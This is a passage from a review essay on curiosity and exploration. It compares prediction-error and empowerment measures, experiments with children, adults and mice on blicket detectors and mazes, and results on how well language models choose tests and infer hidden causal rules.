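where x is the current observation, a the action, f(x, a) the prediction and x′ what actually happens. As the model improves in one part of the environment, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on. In 2018 this worked surprisingly well. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 environments with no reward except prediction error. On 48 Atari games, the better of their two main versions outscored random play in about three quarters of the games, although it never received the score in training. In Breakout, each brick that the ball knocks out makes the pattern of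 the remaining bricks more complicated, so an agent in search of surprises learned to keep the ball in play.

A prediction-error reward also rewards an agent for observing random noise, even when the noise contains nothing to learn. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, so every toss brings one bit of surprise and no information about the coin. An agent watching the tosses would keep receiving reward indefinitely, because even a perfect model cannot predict them. This is usually called the "noisy TV" problem, after the standard illustration of a television showing static. Burda and colleagues put a noisy TV in a maze of nine rooms and let the agent change the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently.

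In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction error, and he soon suggested rewarding the fall in error instead. Later researchers tried ignoring whatever the agent cannot affect. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails for a television with a remote control, because the agent can affect the picture.

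*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several of these signals on a grid of 900 squares. Half of the squares always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the prediction-error agent's world model had an error of 7.11 on the fixed patterns, about what a model would get by guessing grey for every pixel. The agent had spent nearly all its time on the squares with random patterns. The visit-count agent had an error of 5.59, and the agent guided by Schmidhuber's second reward had an error of 2.94. An agent that moved at random did better than all three, with an error of 2.35.

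Bhaskara and Wang's own method reached 1.86. It trains a second network to estimate how much of the error at each square will never go away, and rewards the agent only for the rest. The test favoured random wandering because the grid had no obstacles, and the method has not yet been shown to work in anything larger. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat surprise or novelty as a measure of learning.

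### Empowerment

Empowerment is the measure of control that Wilson and colleagues used in their maze. In the definition that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, it is

𝔈 = max I(A; S′), with I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could mix its actions, whatever it actually does. When each action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of results that the agent can tell apart. Four buttons with four distinct effects give 2 bits. Four buttons with the same effect give 0.

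Noise does not increase empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions carry about their outcomes. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) compares a light switch, a dimmer, and a dial that sets the brightness at random. The switch gives 1 bit, a dimmer with eight distinct levels gives 3 bits, and the random dial gives 0 bits however many levels it has.

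Like empowerment, expected information gain is a mutual information, but it is measured between the outcome and the unknown rule. The difference matters for measuring exploration because empowerment, as Salge and colleagues write, is "not designed to *explore* the environment". It identifies good places to be once the agent knows how things work nearby, and it gives an agent that already has plenty of control no reason to look further. An agent also has to estimate its empowerment from its world model, so it would have to explore an unfamiliar machine before its estimate was reliable.

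A tester who knows the rules can calculate the true value, but must first decide how many steps to look ahead and how finely to distinguish outcomes. The calculation also takes so much computation that researchers usually approximate it, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). Most early work simplified it by having the agent fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on everything the agent has seen so far. That version suits unfamiliar environments better, because an agent that commits to forty presses in advance cannot use what the first press reveals.

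### Control and causal knowledge

Yiu, Gopnik and their colleagues argue that empowerment and causal knowledge rise together. They start from the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. On this account, causal relations are those in which actions predictably produce outcomes, so high mutual information between actions and outcomes is a sign of causation. An agent with a more accurate causal model can therefore bring about more outcomes at will. Conversely, an agent that looks for varied and predictable effects will discover causal relations. A child who finds that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to fetch a toy.

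If they are right, a learner could build up causal knowledge without searching every possible causal model, of which there are far too many. They also hope to avoid the noisy TV problem. Strictly, this is a failure of stand-ins for information gain, such as prediction error, though they describe it as a failure of systems that seek information gain itself. A learner that calculated information gain exactly, and considered the possibility that the picture is random, would soon expect to learn nothing from it.

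Better causal knowledge does not necessarily bring more empowerment. In the blicket example, the learner can light the machine with all three objects and darken it by taking them off. It therefore has the full 1 bit of control over the light while all six hypotheses are still open, and finding the rule adds nothing to that. The knowledge could plausibly give it more control in other situations, for instance after someone took one of the objects away, but then the link depends on which situations the tester includes. Yiu and colleagues mention that the moon causes the tides although nobody can move it, and they acknowledge that a formal connection between causal knowledge and empowerment is still missing.

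### Open settings

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that calculating exact information gain requires a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability, and a model that predicts the outcomes of each test under each hypothesis. The designer of a blicket game can supply both, but a prior is hard to specify for the machine with eight unlabelled buttons because the list of possible rules has no obvious end.

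A list of hypotheses that omits the true rule can be worse than no list. Suppose the blicket machine lights whenever the number of objects on it is odd. A learner with the six hypotheses above tries A alone, then B alone, and sees the light both times. It concludes that the rule is OR and that A and B are the blickets. Its uncertainty has fallen from 2.585 bits to zero, which is a perfect score for information gain, but its conclusion is wrong. It also expects to gain no information from testing C, although that test would expose the mistake.

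Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, needed to measure information gain without hypotheses in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials and build tools. They credited each action in each state with the logarithm of one plus the number of times the player had tried it, so each repeat added less. This measure did not track how far people progressed in the game, whereas the variety of states they visited and their empowerment did. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this is probably because a player can score highly by trying every action everywhere, although most actions do nothing. This is a weakness of the count-based substitute, since exact information gain would give little credit for trying an action that the player already expects to do nothing.

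Their empowerment score tends to rise as a player tries more things, because it adds up control over all the states in the game and treats untried actions as giving almost none. This may explain some of its correlation with progress. The scores also depend on what counts as a state. Lidayan and colleagues included only what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any rise in health, food or similar levels, because otherwise slight differences in the position of trees would have made almost every moment count as a new state.

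ARC-AGI-3 instead counts the actions a player needs to complete a new environment and compares that number with the number people need. This method requires no list of hypotheses, but the count includes both actions from which the player learned something and actions that only carried out the solution.

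## Experiments on exploration in children, adults and animals

### Learning a rule from evidence that someone else chose

Gopnik and Sobel's blicket detector was a machine that no child had seen before, so children's answers about it had to come mainly from what they had just watched. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes one of the early experiments, from a series with children aged two to four. Object A lit the machine alone, object B failed to light it alone, and then the two together lit it twice. The children said that A was a blicket and B was not. In another version, A succeeded alone three times, while B failed alone once and then succeeded alone twice. The children said that both were blickets. In each version, B was on the machine for one failure and two successes, so children who had only counted how often B went with the light would have given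 the same answer about it both times.

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) tested whether children can also learn what kind of rule a machine follows. The second experiment had 74 children, most of them four or five years old, and 82 adults. One group first saw an AND machine, which objects A and C could light only together. Another group saw an OR machine, which A and C could each light alone, and a third group skipped this stage. Everyone then watched the same tests of three new objects, D, E and F. The machine stayed off in three tests of D alone and one of E alone, but it lit for D and F together, then for D, E and F, then for D and F again. These results mean that F is a blicket and D is not if the machine follows an OR rule, but that both are blickets if it follows an AND rule.

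After seeing the AND machine, 92% of the children called D a blicket, but only 25% of the adults did. When the experimenter asked which objects would turn the machine on, 21 of 25 children chose more than one, whereas 18 of 28 adults chose only one. After the OR machine, the two age groups gave similar answers. Only 32% of the children called D a blicket after the OR machine, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. But 68% of the children who had seen the AND machine also called E a blicket, although nobody could have known whether it was one under an AND rule.

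The adults' mistake came from an expectation that is usually right, since most of the thousands of switches and buttons an adult has used work alone. On the AND machine, A and C failed separately but worked together, which contradicts any OR rule that always holds. Adults could keep to an OR rule only by assuming that the machine was unreliable or that the new objects worked differently. Lucas and colleagues accept that adults would learn better in common situations, and claim an advantage for children only in new ones.

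*Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017) added 266 children aged between the four-year-olds and adults of the 2014 experiment. After seeing the AND machine, 56% of six- and seven-year-olds called D a blicket, as did 60% of those aged nine to eleven and 28% of those aged twelve to fourteen. The paper's figures for four-year-olds and adults come from the 2014 experiment, so they are not a new replication. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) reports that the pattern was replicated among low-income children and adults in Peru, and among low-income children in American Head Start preschools.

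Openness does not simply decline with age. In a second experiment, Gopnik and colleagues told people about dolls that played, or refused to play, on risky toys, and asked why. Without evidence either way, adolescents tended to attribute the doll's behavior to its personality. When the evidence pointed to the situation, they changed their minds more readily than adults or six-year-olds. Knowing less can't explain why they were more flexible than the six-year-olds.

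Children can also be slower than adults to give up a belief. In *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change* (2026), a picture of one object gradually turned into another, and children needed more contrary evidence than adults before they recognised the second object. When the same pictures came in random order, children did as well as adults.

These experiments tested learning from evidence that the experimenter chose. A child who watched the AND machine had to draw the right conclusion but did not have to think of trying A and C together. Measuring agency by exploration also requires testing whether a system can come up with such trials itself.

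### Children who run their own tests

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) had 85 four- and five-year-olds at a science museum explore an on-screen blicket detector for themselves. The children first watched a video of two other detectors. For about half of them, the video clearly showed that such machines can follow either an OR rule or an AND rule. The others saw demonstrations that fitted many possible rules. The experimenter then gave each child a third detector with three objects, two of them blickets, and asked the child to figure out how it worked and make it go.

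On average, the children lit the machine within half a minute and went on testing for another two to three minutes. If they had cared only about the light, they could have put all three objects on and stopped. But the experimenter had also asked for an explanation and, after the first success, asked whether they wanted to try anything else, so they may have done some of the extra testing out of politeness.

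For comparison, the researchers calculated that an ideal learner would need an average of 3.55 tests to decide between eleven possible arrangements of rule and blickets. Depending on the group, the children tried between 3.7 and 5.4 different combinations but made between 9 and 15 tests, because they often repeated combinations. Many still stopped before they had enough evidence to identify the blickets. Among children who had seen both kinds of rule in the video, 71% produced enough evidence, compared with 32% of the others.

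By this standard the children explored badly, but they seem to have had more than eleven possibilities in mind. About two thirds of them put the same objects on the machine in a different order, and nearly a fifth tried it empty. Some appeared to be checking whether it worked every time. These tests are useless if the rule must be a simple OR or AND, but the children, unlike the experimenter, didn't know that it must be. If the machine had lit for any odd number of objects, as in the previous section's example, a child who tried A and B together after trying each alone would have discovered that the rule was not a simple OR.

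This explanation is generous, since almost any wasted test fits some hypothesis a child might have held. As Kosoy and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't easily explain why children who had seen both rules in the video tested order and the empty machine about as often as the other children, even though they had less reason to wonder about either.

Experiments that vary how much there is to find out provide better evidence, because restlessness or a liking for the toy would not make children explore more when there is more to learn. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz reported in 2007 that preschoolers do more exploratory play when evidence is confounded, meaning that two possible causes have always occurred together, so nobody can tell which one matters. For example, a child who has only seen A and B light up a machine together still has to find out what each does, unlike a child who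 has seen them tried separately. In a 2024 paper cited by Yiu and colleagues, Azzurra Ruggeri and others found that preschoolers search longer when there is more information to gain.

*Toddlers strategically adapt their information search* reports an experiment in which children between 18 and 36 months used their eyes to steer a torchlight on a screen and find a target. Even the youngest used an informative cue to find it. From 24 months, toddlers also adapted their search to the condition, scanning more in one and looking ahead to the target's likely location in another.

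### Control for its own sake

Some infants appear to explore what they can control, even when they have lost interest in the result. Yiu and colleagues review experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile over the crib. Three-month-olds soon learned to move the mobile by kicking. In similar experiments, babies who could switch on lights by turning their heads kept doing so after they had stopped watching the lights, except for a quick glance to check. A 2023 study found that babies alternate between kicking and lying still. Pausing gives them less movement to enjoy than constant kicking would, but it shows them whether their kicks are the cause.

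Yiu and colleagues separated control from variety by showing 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. The first machine always produced a star of the same size, whichever slot was used. The second produced a star whose size matched the slot, and the third produced stars of random sizes. When the task was to make an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the new extra-small slot on the second machine. Choosing a machine at random would have been right a third of the time.

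The researchers also asked which machine people would keep. For work, which meant making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine, which combined control with variety. For play, 59% of adults chose it but only 31% of children did, and the children's choices were split about evenly among the three machines.

Yiu and colleagues interpret the experiments as evidence that people seek empowerment. The answers about work only weakly support this, because only the second machine could make different things on demand, and anyone who understood the machines would choose it for work. The question about play better tests whether people like control for its own sake, and adults apparently do. The children's answers fit information gain at least as well as empowerment, since each child had seen only nine stars come out of the random machine and might reasonably have suspected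 a pattern.

In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, the slots on one machine controlled the stars' brightness while their size varied at random, and the slots on the other controlled size while brightness varied at random. Asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the right slot out of eight, and the results for an extra-bright star were similar. Both groups could therefore ignore conspicuous noise, which is hard for an agent rewarded for prediction error. Participants placed the stars themselves this time, but everyone had to put three stars in each of six slots and could choose only the order. The study shows what people learned from a fixed set of tests, but not whether they would have chosen good tests themselves.

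### A game with no stated goal

Crafter, the Minecraft-like game, comes closer to free exploration. Lidayan and colleagues showed players what the controller's buttons did, told them nothing about a goal or a score, and let them play for up to 20 minutes. They analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over, because the game was too hard for younger children. They based exploration scores on how much of the map each player covered and how many of the game's 'achievements' the player unlocked, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe.

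The same researchers trained two agents by intrinsic motivation alone. One, NovelD, earned a large reward whenever it crossed from familiar states into new ones. The other, APT, earned reward for reaching as wide a variety of states as possible. A third agent had no built-in curiosity and earned reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements. The researchers trained each kind of agent 13 times, for a million steps each time.

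Adults outscored both curiosity-driven agents on every measure of exploration. The agent trained directly on achievements did better than those two, and unlocked about as large a share of achievements per game as the adults did. But the agents needed over a hundred times as many interactions with the game as people to reach similar performance, a difference that final scores alone don't show.

Children and adults both showed the pattern described in the previous section. Their achievements rose with the variety of states they visited and with their empowerment, but not with the count-based estimate of information gain. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, an earlier abstract from the same project (2023), reported a positive correlation for information gain too, so the missing correlation seems to depend on details of the data or the analysis. Children matched adults on the count-based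 estimate but achieved less, which might mean that they tried just as many things but made less use of what they found.

The correlations don't show what motivated the players. A player who makes a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and so reaches new states and gains new abilities, whether the goal was variety, control or just the iron. Behaviour didn't reliably indicate motive even in the trained agents, whose rewards were known. APT was rewarded for variety, yet it visited less varied states than the other two trained agents.

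Goals may have guided the children's exploration as well. Ten children talked to themselves enough for the researchers to classify what they said. Those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff", unlocked more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. The share of questions in their speech was not related to achievements. With only ten children, this result is only a hint, but it is a reason to doubt that human exploration is purely information seeking, as the strong form of the proposal would suggest.

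Crafter was also more familiar to the people than to the agents. Seventy-seven percent of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, and everyone knew that trees give wood and that skeletons are dangerous. The agents had to learn such things from scratch, which must explain some of the hundredfold difference.

### Mice in the dark

Mice are a useful comparison because they can't have learned about mazes from text or games. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses the behaviour of 19 mice, each left alone for seven hours in a cage connected to a dark maze with 63 forks and 64 dead ends. Ten were thirsty and could get water at one of the dead ends. The other nine had all they needed in the cage.

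The thirsty mice learned the six correct turns in a row that lead to the water after about ten drinks, but they kept exploring. They spent 84% of their time in the maze neither heading for the water nor going home, compared with 95% for the unrewarded mice. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that mice find patrolling rewarding in itself.

To measure how efficiently the mice explored, the researchers counted each mouse's visits to dead ends until it had seen half of them. The mice needed about 83 visits, compared with 32 for a perfect explorer and about 139 for a random walker.

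Kauvar, Doyle and Haber (2023), in *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents*, built a simulated labyrinth for Plan2Explore, then a leading curiosity-driven agent, which learns a world model and plans with it. They found some similarities between the agent and animals, but the agent was "dramatically less efficient than mice". It had to make sense of a simulated three-dimensional world from camera images, whereas mice are burrowing animals adapted to tunnels. The gap therefore partly reflects how engineers had programmed curiosity by 2023 and partly the mice's natural advantage, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

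Mice are also quick to notice change. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes a test in which a small rubber ball was either in a box from the beginning or added after ten minutes. Mice approached the ball sooner when it was added later, while a standard version of Dreamer, another agent with a learned world model, took longer. Each condition had only five mice, but the difference in direction matters because an agent in an unfamiliar environment may have to notice changes in things it has already explored.

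A system can explore efficiently without learning. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a walker with a few of the mice's turning habits, such as carrying on through a fork instead of turning back, and alternating left and right. It had no memory of where it had been, yet it explored about 87% as efficiently as the mice. An observer who measured only how quickly it covered the maze might easily have concluded that it was curious and had a map. The evidence that mice learn comes from their later behaviour. When the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees, so that any scent trail pointed the wrong way, three of four mice still went to the correct place first.

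Conversely, a poor explorer can be a good learner. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, studied mutant mice that lack both the neocortex and the hippocampus, which researchers usually consider essential to rapid learning and memory. The mutants still solved a complex maze, applied what they had learned to similar ones and remembered the task for weeks. Their main weakness was inefficient exploration, which delayed their learning. The researchers' modelling suggests that normal mice do much of their learning before the first reward, while they build a model of the maze.

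### When people stop exploring

In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (2025), Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues gave people a virtual copy of the mouse maze, where they could see only a step or two ahead. People collected an average of 16.4 rewards in an hour and mice 18.6, and about 30% of each species showed a sudden improvement. But people stopped exploring once they knew the way to the reward, so they didn't learn direct routes to it from other parts of the maze. The mice kept exploring, and many of them learned such routes.

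The people had worked out how to earn money and were earning it, so they had little reason to learn more unless the maze was going to change. A simple count of exploration doesn't account for this, so it would penalise them for being sensible and oddly rank the mice as the better agents.

Prior knowledge sometimes slowed people down. Some followed one wall all the way round, a maze-solving trick they had learned elsewhere. Like the adults with the AND machine, they applied an old solution when a little more attention to the new problem would have helped.

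A standard reinforcement-learning agent did far worse in the same maze. It found no rewards until the researchers gave it its coordinates, and then needed 100,000 steps to learn the best route. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, found a few rewards in 600 steps, the most its context allowed. Neither result is strong evidence about current systems.

Slow exploration can come from caution rather than poor learning, so a test that counts steps can penalize cautious animals. In the navigation task of *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), ordinary trained agents finished in about 7 steps and mice in about 14. The mice often hesitated near the entrance and kept to the walls. When the researchers trained an agent to avoid variable outcomes as well as to earn reward, it also took about 14 steps and moved much more like a mouse.

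### From children and mice to machines

In children, exploration comes with other traits that people associate with agency. The child who tests the blicket detector also has wants of her own, remembers what she learned the day before, and explores toys and puddles without having been trained to. These traits usually occur together in children, which makes exploration a fair indicator of the rest, but engineers can build them into AI systems separately. NovelD explores because a formula rewards it for exploring, so its exploration is no evidence that it has any other aim.

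Animal-like exploration can also arise in more than one way. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes a virtual zebrafish trained without external reward, using only a drive computed from its own world model, and reports that the model predicts real zebrafish behaviour and brain activity. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), agents that had to find food and survive, without a world model of that kind, also developed structured exploration like that of foraging insects and rodents. If curiosity and a reward for staying alive can both lead to such behaviour, we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one produced it.

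It is also not obvious that AI agents should explore the way children do. Gopnik argues that a long, protected childhood evolved to let children explore broadly before they face the demands of adult life. On this account, children can spend three minutes on a machine they have already switched on because adults look after them. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* suggests that young minds are naturally more exploratory and less efficient as a result. An agent in charge of a company's servers has no such protection, and its employer would not want it to try every command in a different order.

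Language models raise a further problem because they learn from text that people wrote, which includes descriptions of blicket experiments and probably much advice on how to test one thing at a time. A model that tries A, then B, then both may have come up with that plan itself, as a four-year-old would have, or it may be following a procedure it learned from the text. It could equally have absorbed the adult habit of expecting OR rules.

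The design of the confounded-evidence experiments is easier to apply to AI models than any comparison of scores. A tester could give a model observations that either establish the rule or leave two explanations open, with no limit on how many tests it can then run. A system following a fixed procedure would run the same tests in both cases, while one that explores in order to learn should stop early in the first case and, in the second, choose the test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

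## Language models in experiments on hidden causes

Early comparisons of language models with children gave the models nothing to explore. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models to solve practical problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Adults picked the useful object 96% of the time, children 85%, and GPT-4, the best of the models, 76%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 9%. When asked only which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 did about as well as the adults.

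Yiu and her colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. But GPT-4's performance was much closer to the children's than to text-davinci-003's, so the result was weak evidence that the limit would last.

The same researchers also gave several models text descriptions of the tests that children had run on a blicket detector. The models failed to work out what kind of rule the detector followed. Because the children had chosen the tests, the experiment tested whether the models could draw conclusions from evidence, not whether they could gather good evidence themselves.

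### Bad tests and bad conclusions

In the text game that GX-Chen and colleagues built in 2025, the model chooses its own tests. At each step, it puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and learns whether the light is on. Two of the four or eight objects are blickets. After 32 steps, or sooner if it chooses to stop, the model must say whether each object is a blicket. It succeeds only if every answer is right. The researchers compared the models with the information-seeking program described earlier and with another program that played and answered at random.

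The information-seeking program succeeded every time under both kinds of rule. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and under AND rules than under OR rules. At times, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ruled out hypotheses more slowly than the random program. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ. All these models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

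The close link between information gain and success in the eight-object game is not very surprising, because a player who has not ruled out the alternatives has to guess. Longer games and longer answers were both associated with slightly worse results.

A control experiment gives better evidence about why the models failed. GX-Chen and colleagues gave each model the record of a game in which the information-seeking program had ruled out all but one possible rule, and asked which objects were blickets. With eight objects and an AND rule, every model did better with this record than with one from a game played by GPT-4o, so poor tests had caused some of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 became nearly perfect, so its main weakness was choosing tests. GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR, although the evidence was conclusive in both cases, so it was also drawing wrong conclusions.

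One of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers shows how the two problems can combine. The blickets were objects 5 and 7, under an AND rule. According to the model's account, the objects were placed on the machine one at a time, and the light came on when object 7 was added to the others. The light went off when object 7 was removed and came on again when it was put back. The model concluded that object 7 probably worked alone. A player could test this by removing object 5 and leaving object 7 on.

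The models also resembled adults in the researchers' text version of the 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues. Even after evidence that the machine followed an AND rule, most of them tended to interpret new evidence as if the rule were OR. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect the models learned this tendency from text written by adults, but did not test that explanation.

One remedy is to have the model first write many candidate rules as short computer programs. The harness discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then looks for the action that would eliminate the most candidates, and the harness runs each program to check whether it still fits the observations. With enough candidates, the model explored better and answered as well under AND as under OR. This fits the idea that its initial beliefs favoured OR too strongly. The harness also kept track of the remaining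 candidates for the model, which probably helped too.

### Adults and newer models at the same machine

In the earlier experiments where adults did badly with AND rules, they only watched tests that somebody else chose. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let some adults choose their own tests. They recruited 306 people aged 22 to 35 and gave them four objects and a machine that responds to "nexioms", a new word meant to avoid associations with blickets. A third of the participants were explorers, who ran their own tests and stopped when they liked. Each person in another third watched one explorer's tests and results. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own. Half of each group had an AND machine and half had an OR machine.

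Under the AND rule, 69% of the explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers. Explorers and watchers saw the same evidence, so the amount of information can't explain the difference between them. Explorers could choose tests that addressed their own doubts, whereas a watcher with different doubts might have found some of those tests irrelevant. Counting bits on the assumption that everyone starts with even odds would miss this. The proposers' result is harder to interpret, because almost anybody would be confused by results that don't belong to the test they have in mind.

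Six language models also played as explorers, with 24 games under each rule. To succeed, a player had to name both the right objects and the right rule.

| Player | Success, AND | Success, OR | Average tests in successful AND games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who explored | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
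| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that strong models generally remained below the "top" humans on AND rules, but they chose those six people because they answered perfectly, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The six needed fewer tests than GPT-5, averaging 8.5 under AND rules. GPT-5 needed slightly fewer than the typical successful adult.

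The DeepSeek reasoner and o4-mini, two of the weaker models, used the fewest tests in the AND games they got right, but they got most AND games wrong. A low count can mean that a player stopped too soon, which probably happened to some of the adults as well. All the explorers under AND averaged 9.6 tests and the successful ones averaged 11.2, which implies that those who failed averaged about six. A tester who rewards players for using few actions therefore also has to check that they learned the rule.

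Samiei and colleagues also write that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their experiment can't establish this, because no model watched another player's tests. That comparison would also mean something different for a language model. If a second copy of GPT-5 received the first copy's full record of tests and results, the two would have nearly the same prompt, apart from any reasoning the first copy had written down, so choosing the tests would add little.

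By April 2026, the basic task had become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every game with a fixed AND or OR rule without special help, although its instructions named the two kinds of rule in advance.

### Trying to prove a guess wrong

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that the set fits, and keeps the wrong guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would disprove the guess, because that set fits the rule but not the guess. Wason found that people who tried more sets that contradicted their own guess tended to find the rule sooner. The habit of looking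 mainly for support is called confirmation bias.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a similar game, with 80 hidden-rule problems each. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess and then proposes three numbers to test. The researchers counted how many tests contradicted the guess and how many fitted it. Qwen3-32B, in the mode where it reasons before it answers, made 14 contradicting tests for every 100 that fitted, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 66 contradicting tests for every 100 that fitted, and found the rule in 73%. Across the eleven models, those with a higher ratio of contradicting tests tended to find the rule more often. The scoring is generous because a model gets credit for any correct guess, even if it later switches to a wrong one.

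Two prompts that psychologists had developed for people also helped models that reasoned before answering, raising their average success from 42% to about 56%. With the first prompt, the player takes a property of the last test and constructs a new set that is the opposite in that respect. Qwen3-32B made 54 contradicting tests per 100 with this prompt and found the rule in 61% of games. With the second, the player looks for two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so that a set which breaks one is an example of the other. Models that answered directly gained little from the first prompt and did slightly worse with the second.

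The "opposites" prompt also helped in a blicket game whose hidden rule could be AND, OR or exclusive OR, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%. The researchers also trained Qwen models on number-game tests that the same models had produced with the prompt. The trained models then did better at the blicket game without the prompt, though not as well as with it. So this is a weakness in strategy that developers can partly correct by training.

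The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests is not always a good measure of exploration. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a fitting test can also disprove a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. If the rule were "even numbers going up by two" and the player guessed "increasing numbers", then 1, 2, 3 would fit the guess but get a no. The ratio works in their game because the hidden rules are mostly broad. A player who always chose contradicting tests would also be following a habit.

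Turning on reasoning in three sizes of Qwen3 raised success in all three, but it did not make the models test their guesses harder. The share of contradicting tests fell, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better guesses or better use of the answers. Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found a similar pattern in a task that scores the choice of evidence separately from the conclusions drawn from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence. This supports the weak form of the proposal, since a test that supplies all the evidence would capture most of the benefit of reasoning but miss the choice of evidence, which improved less.

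### Changing one thing at a time

In the blicket game, no object affects another, but many real systems have chains of causes. For example, fertiliser may raise a crop's yield by making the leaves grow, and a trial that varies only the fertiliser can't show whether it also acts on the yield directly. To find out, the experimenter has to run a controlled experiment, varying the fertiliser while holding leaf growth fixed.

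In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models can identify causes by gathering data. An agent receives a list of variables and a budget for observations and experiments. It has to say which variables directly affect an outcome and by how much. The variables have random strings for names, so the agent can't rely on what it already knows about a subject such as farming.

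The researchers ran a control like GX-Chen's on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they supplied the results of controlled experiments, the model named exactly the right variables in 14 of 15 tasks. When the supplied experiments varied one variable and left the others free, it did so in 9 of 15. It could interpret good evidence but often failed to recognise that the evidence was of the wrong kind, although it could have obtained more. It was also poor at producing good evidence. In another 15 tasks, it had a full diagram of the causal links and only had to estimate the size of each effect, but it never ran a controlled experiment.

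Of the errors they could trace, Liu and colleagues attribute 94% to experimental design in their main tasks, where effects are linear, and 85% in harder tasks, where effects are curved. "Design" here covers everything that goes wrong before the agent has set up a valid comparison, so these figures are not the share of errors due to badly chosen experiments alone. In 80% of the linear cases that the researchers could check, the agent had already collected enough data to identify the direct causes by statistical analysis but had not done the analysis. Agents with four basic statistical tools and the smallest budget succeeded more often than agents with no tools and 125 times the budget.

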